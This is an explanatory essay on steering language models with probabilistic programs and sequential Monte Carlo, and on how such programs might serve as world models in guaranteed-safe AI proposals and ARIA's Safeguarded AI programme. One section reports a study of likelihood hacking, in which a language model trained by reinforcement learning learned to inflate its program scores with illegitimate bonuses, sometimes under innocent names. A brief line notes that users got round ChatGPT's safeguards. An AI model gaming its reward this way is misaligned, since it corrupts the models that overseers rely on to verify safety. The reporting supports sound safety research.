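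Suppose a model can start a sentence in two ways. It chooses opening A with probability 0.9, but only 1% of the endings it would then write satisfy the rule. It chooses opening B with probability 0.1, and 80% of those endings are valid. Bayes' rule gives the share of valid sentences that start with B:

P(B | valid) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.08 / 0.089 ≈ 0.90

A system that took both the model's probabilities and the rule into account would therefore choose B about 90% of the time. Blocking instead starts with A 90% of the time, because neither opening breaks the rule, and then forces the sentence into one of the rare allowed endings. The result obeys the rule but is often text the model would almost never have written.

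SMC corrects this by keeping many drafts as particles. Whenever blocking removes options from a draft, the algorithm multiplies that draft's weight by the share of probability left. If the rule takes effect right after the opening, 900 drafts starting with A get a weight of 0.01 each, or 9 in total, and 100 starting with B get 0.8 each, or 80 in total. Copying drafts in proportion to weight then gives about 101 that start with A and 899 that start with B. As in the truck example, a small set can miss the right answer. With ten drafts, there is a 35% chance that all of them start with A.

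In the short workshop paper *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach and LLaMPPL, a Python library for writing the steering programs. They asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. With blocking, the model wrote "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and got stuck. With SMC, it wrote "it will buy $100B in debt per month" and carried on normally.

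Many useful rules concern meaning as well as grammar. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) added checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing a half-written Python program to see whether it crashes. Their paper, *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They used ten particles. The scores below are accuracies, except the molecule score, which measures how drug-like the molecule is.

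| Task | Model alone | With grammar blocking | Full SMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a goal in a planning language | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Designing molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Python for data science | 0.21 | not used | 0.41 |
| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

On three of the four tasks, small models with SMC beat models more than eight times larger. Part of the advantage came from extra information, since the unaided model could not run its code. Copying good drafts midway also helped, and the score on the planning task fell from 0.42 to 0.26 without it. The weight correction from the two-openings example added only modest gains. Loula and colleagues suggest that blocking distorts code less than it distorts ordinary prose.

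The final weights also partly indicated which answers were right. Their correlation with the score was about 0.8 on three tasks but only 0.37 on data science, where a program can run without crashing and still be wrong.

Blocking is also slow if the system has to check more than 100,000 tokens at every step. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, COLM 2025) describes an algorithm that checks only the tokens the model is likely to choose. It draws a token and tests it. If the rule forbids that token, the algorithm removes it from the list and draws again. This gives the same distribution as checking every token, and usually takes two or three tests.

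SMC still needs to know what share of the probability was on permitted tokens, which the algorithm no longer computes. It estimates the share by drawing on until it finds a second permitted token (which may be the same one again):

estimate = (1 − probability of the tokens rejected before the first success) / (1 + total number of rejections)

For example, a vocabulary might have two tokens, a permitted one with probability 0.8 and a forbidden one with probability 0.2. If both successes come without a rejection (64% of the time), the estimate is 1. If the rejection comes between the successes (16%), it is 0.5. If the rejection comes first (20%), it is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. None of these estimates equals the true value of 0.8, but their probability-weighted average does, and SMC only requires the average to be correct.

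On a pattern-matching task, the new sampler took 0.13 seconds per example, compared with 6.91 seconds for full blocking, with no loss of accuracy. Adding the weights and several particles raised the share of valid documents in JSON, a common data format, from 78% to 90%, and accuracy on the planning task from 18% to 53%. It made no real difference to pattern matching or molecules, where the checker could already detect whether a draft had any valid ending. For JSON, the time per document also rose, from 3.8 seconds to 10.5.

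In *Self-Steering Language Models*, Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write the steering program as well as the text. In their system, DisCIPL, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the task and writes a program that specifies how to extend a draft, how to score it and how to check the finished text. Copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, then write the text under SMC. The tasks include writing sentences with an exact number of characters or with given words in given positions, and solving puzzles such as planning a trip or a shopping list within a budget. The table gives the share of valid answers and, in brackets, a coherence score out of ten from another language model.

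| Method | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 0.04 (9.0) | 0.60 (7.8) | 0.08 (8.7) |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.24 (9.1) | 0.87 (9.3) | 0.25 (9.4) |
| DisCIPL with SMC | 0.81 (5.7) | 0.88 (7.5) | 0.42 (6.4) |
| o1 | 0.95 (7.7) | 0.99 (8.8) | 0.82 (9.0) |

GPT-4o could write a program for a task that it failed when it tried to write the answer directly, but the resulting prose was clumsier. Its programs also tended to compare drafts after every word. On one task, this discarded the drafts containing the required words because those words were improbable in ordinary text.

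### What is left for the explicit model to do

The last row of the DisCIPL table, which shows results for OpenAI's o1, is awkward for Mansinghka's approach. o1, a model from 2024, reasons at length before it answers, without a probabilistic program. It produced more valid answers than DisCIPL on all three sets of tasks, and more coherent ones. Grand and colleagues write that DisCIPL matches and sometimes outperforms o1, but this can be true only of individual tasks, not of these averages.

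The other comparisons are also dated, because they used models that are now obsolete. CLIPS far outperformed GPT-4V, which gave the true goal a probability of only 0.29, and LaBToM outperformed GPT-4o, whose best correlation with human ratings was 0.52. These scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do in the same mazes. The tests that removed parts of CLIPS and LaBToM remain more useful, because they show which parts of the explicit model account for the results.

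Current language models can also write a probabilistic program when they need a posterior, run it and read off the result, which is close to what Wong and colleagues proposed. This undermines the case for a fixed architecture in which the language model only translates, but the program is still useful because people can check it. An engineer can open the tug-of-war code and notice a missing "not". A reasoning model also writes out its steps, but its answer may not follow from them, whereas Church computes its answer from the code. The program would keep this advantage even if the language model were just as accurate on its own, but only for readers who look at the code.

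In a 2026 essay in *Daedalus*, Tenenbaum argues that a system should start with the ability to model the world and use language to extend it, as children do. He says the industry does the reverse, building systems that learn language first and call on other tools to make up for their gaps. He points to how uneven language models are. GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a hard high-school mathematics contest in December 2025, but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. The criticism is fair for that model at that time, but it doesn't show that probabilistic programs would fix the problem.

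His more direct evidence is a prototype that writes a small world model for each new situation. Tenenbaum and his colleagues tested it on questions about sports such as tug-of-war and canoe racing, and had participants invent complications, such as an athlete having just taken an energy drink. The prototype added the new factor to its program, and its judgments were closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning only in words. He calls the work preliminary and gives no figures in the essay. He also concedes that in every domain where the researchers had built highly predictive models of human reasoning, people had written at least part of the world model by hand.

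Tenenbaum expects that with coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, Bayesian models that once took weeks to program will take a day or less. If he is right, better language models will make explicit world models much easier to produce, and most of the human effort will go into checking whether the programs describe the world correctly.

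## Probabilistic programs in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI

If engineers can read a world model line by line, they may be able to prove properties of a machine that acts in the world it describes. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose basing AI safety on such proofs. They argue that testing can find failures but can't show that none are left. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. A guaranteed-safe system would come with a number, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, and a supporting argument that outsiders could check.

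Mansinghka is not one of the paper's 17 authors, but his collaborators Tan Zhi-Xuan and Joshua Tenenbaum are, as is Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the SMCP3 paper. In the acknowledgements, the authors thank Mansinghka and five other people for "valuable contributions and feedback". This does not show that he endorses the framework, and he has made no known public statement for or against it, so the argument for using his group's work in this way is the authors' rather than his.

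### The three parts

The framework has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For a self-driving car, the specification might be that the probability of a collision on any trip stays below one in a million. The world model gives the probable results of each action the car could take. The verifier checks whether the car's behaviour meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The AI that drives the car can remain a black box, because the verifier only has to check its behaviour.

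Formally, the world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because some uncertainty, which economists call Knightian, is hard to express as a single probability. In the traffic-light program, an engineer might know only that between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred sets of lights are being carried by vehicles. The posterior for "carried" could then be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.89. Ignoring the lights is safe only if they are on a truck, so a cautious verifier has to use 0.07.

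An ordinary probabilistic program defines one distribution, so it meets only part of this requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using sets for human behaviour in particular, since they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and accurate. The verifier would have to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. This avoids having to predict people, but if the set is very broad, almost no useful action will pass verification.

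The specification draws least on the work of Mansinghka's group. Engineers already write specifications for narrow properties such as collision avoidance. "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify, because harm depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases. An easily measured substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises against it.

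### Three ways to get a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues cite the group's papers mainly when discussing the world model, and they describe three ways to build one. People can write it by hand, and the examples of probabilistic programs used for this include 3DP3. Language models can write it, as in *From Word Models to World Models*. Or a system can learn it from data, for which they cite Bayes3D, a later system from the group that refines a rough 3D model step by step, and AutoGP, which uses SMC. They also list Gen, SMCP3 and the group's work on differentiating probabilistic programs as tools that could help.

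The paper ranks world models from level 0, where there is no explicit model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world and no model is needed. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model. At level 4, someone has formally proved that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. The paper puts world models written by hand at level 4 or 5, those written by language models at 2, 3 or possibly 4, and those learned from data at 2, or 4 if they pass further checks.

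The first of these ratings is too generous for the cited example, 3DP3, which lets solid objects pass through one another and so could hardly count as a sound simplification of physics. A more basic problem is that the framework needs a model of what happens after an action, but 3DP3 infers the current arrangement of a scene, and AutoGP forecasts a time series without modeling how actions might change it. The papers show that probabilistic programs are a good notation for world models and that machines can learn some of these programs, but none of the papers supplies a world model that a verifier could use to approve a robot's next move.

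### What the verifier can promise

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Probabilistic inference that converges on the right answer given unlimited computing is at level 6. Sequential Monte Carlo has this property, since its estimates approach the exact posterior as the number of particles grows. But a real system has to stop at some point, and convergence alone doesn't show how large the remaining error is.

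Suppose a car's plan leads to a crash in one out of every 100,000 simulated futures. There is a 99% chance that 1,000 independent simulations would contain no crash, and the estimated risk would then be zero. Statisticians can avoid this mistake in simple simulation because, after n independent simulations without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 1,000 simulations, the lowest limit they can support is about 0.3%. This formula doesn't apply to SMC, whose particles are not independent because the algorithm copies the good ones. Researchers have proved finite-sample limits for SMC under certain conditions, and the framework paper cites one such result. A verifier with a limit of this kind could reach level 8, but someone would have to show that the conditions hold for the model being used.

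Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. The group has a better candidate for this level, which the framework paper doesn't cite. *SPPL* (Saad, Rinard and Mansinghka, 2020) presented a probabilistic programming language that computes exact answers, without sampling error. The paper appeared at the programming-languages conference PLDI in 2021.

SPPL translates a program into a tree. Some nodes are choices between alternatives with given probabilities, others join independent variables, and the leaves are simple distributions. One of the paper's examples has a student who is equally likely to come from India or the USA. Indian grades run from 0 to 10, and 10% of Indian students have a perfect 10. American grades run from 0 to 4, and 15% of American students have a perfect 4. The remaining grades are spread evenly over each range. Now suppose the evidence is that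 the student is either an American with a grade above 3 or someone with a grade between 8 and 10, but not exactly 10. The calculation is:

- India: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09
- USA: 0.5 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.25) ≈ 0.181
- P(India | evidence) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.181) ≈ 0.33

SPPL gets this result by editing the tree. It deletes the branch for Indian students with a perfect 10, narrows the two even spreads to 8–10 and 3–4, and adjusts the probabilities of the remaining branches. Saad and colleagues proved that the result is always another tree of the same kind, so users can add more evidence or ask further questions without starting again. Trees can become very large, so SPPL merges repeated parts. In one time-series model, this cut the tree from about 29 quadrillion nodes to 1,787.

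In exchange, SPPL restricts what users can write. It rules out loops with no fixed limit, formulas that combine several random variables, and arbitrary priors on continuous parameters. The truck program fits within these rules, but neural networks and linear regression with unknown real-valued coefficients don't. 3DP3 and AutoGP would be ruled out too, since 3DP3 renders images from many continuous positions at once and AutoGP puts priors on the continuous parameters of its kernels. SPPL therefore offers its strong guarantee only for models much simpler than the ones the group is known for.

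### Checking whether a hiring rule is fair

Saad and colleagues tested SPPL on a small verification problem with all three of the framework's parts. The system to check is a decision tree that decides whom to hire. The world model is a program that generates random applicants. The specification says that the tree must hire qualified minority applicants nearly as often as other qualified applicants:

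P(hired | minority, qualified) / P(hired | not minority, qualified) > 1 − ε

If a tree selected 30% of the first group and 40% of the second for hiring, the ratio would be 0.75. With ε set at 0.15, the ratio has to exceed 0.85, so the tree would fail.

The 15 tasks combined five trees with three models of the population. SPPL took between 0.01 and 0.12 seconds on each. VeriFair, an earlier tool that estimates the ratio by sampling, took between 0.9 and 152 seconds, and SPPL was 19 to 3,500 times faster. FairSquare, another earlier tool, ran out of time on one task and took up to 264 seconds on the others, where SPPL was 83 to 2,934 times faster. But these tasks were only a third of the original benchmark. The rest involved neural networks and support-vector machines, which VeriFair and FairSquare can handle but SPPL can't.

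The verdicts are at least as interesting as the speeds:

| Decision tree | Independent traits | Linked traits, model 1 | Linked traits, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 conditions | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| 14 conditions | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| 16 conditions | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| 16 conditions, variant | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| 44 conditions | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |

Two of the trees are fair if applicants' traits are independent and unfair if the traits are linked. SPPL's arithmetic is exact in both cases. Whether an employer should trust a result of "fair" depends on which model describes the real applicants, and SPPL can't determine that.

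### Errors in the inference itself

The group has also worked on two less visible ways a guarantee can fail. One is inference code that computes the wrong posterior, for instance because its proposal can never produce "carried" in the truck example. In a 2019 paper, Lew, Cusumano-Towner, Mansinghka and two colleagues described a type system that tracks which random choices a program can make and rejects such mismatches before the program runs. They proved that inference programs that pass this check are sound. ADEV, by Lew, Huot, Staton and Mansinghka, offers a similar guarantee for the gradients that learning algorithms use. *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (2024) draws on both for methods that fit an approximate posterior by optimisation. These proofs show that an algorithm targets the correct answer, but not how close it will get in the time available.

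The other problem is that computers usually make random choices with rounded numbers, so a choice with a stated probability of 0.01 may really have a slightly different one. Saad, Mansinghka and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with the Fast Loaded Dice Roller, which builds exact probabilities out of fair coin flips. Seven flips have 128 equally likely outcomes. To get exactly one in a hundred, a program can assign one outcome to "carried" and 99 to "fixed", and start again if it gets any of the other 28. The Dice Roller does this with few flips. The error it removes is tiny compared with the error in most models, but a proof that assumes exact probabilities is strictly valid only if the machine produces them.

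For more general programs, *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2022), from outside the group, presents a method for computing upper and lower limits on the posterior. The true posterior is certain to lie between these limits, but they may be too far apart to be useful.

### A proof about the model is not a proof about the world

The main objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that all its guarantees are relative to the world model. The fairness results and the truck program without its "carried" hypothesis both show this on a small scale. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies.

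They first point out that a world model can include doubt about itself, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001:

- for 100 steps, 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90
- for 1,000 steps, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. To keep the guarantee at 99% over those steps, the chance of an error would have to be about one in 100,000 per step. These are worst-case figures, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident. But the formula also assumes that if the model has been right so far, the chance of an error at the next step is at most 0.001. If that limit applies only to each step separately, the worst case is 1 − nε, which is still 0.90 after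 100 steps but zero after 1,000.

The formula is correct, but it needs a value for ε, which can't be calculated from the model alone if the model lacks the right explanation. Engineers would have to estimate ε by comparing the model with the world, so they would still need the kind of testing that the framework was supposed to improve on. Testing a model's predictions may still be easier than testing every behaviour of an AI, because the same model can be used for many systems.

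The second reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This is the weakest of the three replies. The AI's knowledge might be spread through a neural network in a form nobody can audit. A guarantee also has to cover every way of causing harm, while an attacker needs to understand only one.

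Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that regulators and the public can at least challenge the assumptions in an explicit model. This is a persuasive defence of explicit models and is close to Mansinghka's own argument, but it supports a more modest claim than "guaranteed" suggests.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong, with a simple backup controller ready to take over. Another suggestion is to approve the AI for short periods only. This helps only if engineers check the model against reality between periods, because without those checks ten periods of 100 steps are no safer than one of 1,000.

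Sympathetic readers have raised the same difficulty about getting a good enough model. The forum post *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent* discusses a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the framework, to block actions using an oracle that estimates the probability of harm. Its writer agrees that "obtaining a Bayesian oracle" is the hard part. The review *Guaranteed-Safe AI* notes that the agenda requires researchers to "solve ontology", which roughly means making the model's concepts match the things people care about. Nobody knows how to write a variable for "harm", but probabilistic programs help where the concepts are simple. For example, an engineer can write a rule about carried traffic lights because the program has a variable called "carried".

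### Language models that cheat at modelling

People can't write a model of everything by hand, so the framework depends heavily on AI to write world models. The AI could learn to write programs that score well without describing the world any better, a problem that Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) call likelihood hacking in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*.

The usual score for a probabilistic program is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed data. A valid program's probabilities for all possible datasets sum to 1, so it can raise the score for one dataset only by lowering it for others. For three coin flips, a fair-coin model gives each of the eight possible results a probability of 1/8 and a score of −2.08. But many probabilistic languages also let users add an arbitrary bonus to the score, which experts can use legitimately. A bonus of 3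 raises the score for every result to 0.92. Each result then has a "probability" of about 2.5, and the eight sum to about 20 instead of 1.

Karwowski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write programs for three coin flips, with this score as the reward. By the fifth step, both of their training runs had produced programs whose probabilities didn't add up to 1. Some of these scored 7 to 20, although a program whose probabilities do add up to 1 can't score above zero. The language model sometimes gave the bonus an innocent name such as "regularisation". Scores above zero were still rare, with 64 of 17,522 working programs in one run and 42 of 17,042 in the other. The instructions had listed the bonus command among the permitted tools. The runs lasted fewer than 30 steps, so they show that the exploit is easy to find but not how common it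 would become with longer training.

The proposed remedy is a restricted language with three rules. A program must observe each data point exactly once, can't add arbitrary bonuses, and can't add two distributions together so that the result no longer totals 1. Karwowski and colleagues proved that no program obeying these rules can hack its likelihood. On average, the program whose predictions are closest to the true distribution then gets the best score. They also built checkers for two widely used systems, PyMC and Stan. The PyMC checker rejected all 20 likelihood hacks they tested and accepted a program without one, though they had picked the 20 from exploits already found.

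The rules also exclude some legitimate programs. Of 1,163 Stan models collected from the web, 62% fitted the restricted language with at most minor changes, and Karwowski and colleagues project 79.5% after two improvements. They mention that there can be good reasons to observe a variable more than once when using nested inference in Gen. AutoGP prevents this kind of cheating more simply, because every formula in its tiny language defines a proper distribution. Languages that give the model-writing AI more freedom need more of this checking. A program that passes can still be a poor model, because the rules only prevent cheating on the score.

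### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the framework paper's joint lead author, was the programme's first director. In 2024, ARIA planned to build a complete workflow in which AI systems would produce solutions with quantitative safety guarantees for areas such as energy grids and supply chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, £18 million of the £59 million was to go to a non-profit that would develop the machine-learning part.

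ARIA cancelled that part in late 2025. In an interview with ARIA (2025), published that November, the programme's leaders said they had abandoned the selection partway through and widened the work on mathematical tools instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview explains that general AI had advanced faster than expected, so it made more sense to build tools for the coming models than to develop specialised ones. ARIA also now says that events have disproved the programme's assumption that companies might not release high-risk AI openly. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, has taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

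A revised plan in May 2026 moved the applications to cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure, including code that runs on millions of Android devices. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a program's code already describes much of what a verifier needs to know, so the gap between model and world is narrower than on a street. AI was also getting better at writing formally verified code. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported a success rate of 82% in the language Dafny, though only 27% in Lean. Some gap between model and world remains. According to the framework paper, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

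The change leaves probabilistic world models with a smaller role in the programme, mostly in its theoretical work. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active project on probability theory for safe AI, led by Sam Staton at Oxford. Staton developed ADEV with Mansinghka and co-wrote the likelihood-hacking study, which the programme funded. In a research agenda, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests using probabilistic programs as world models to help turn arguments in ordinary language into formal ones.
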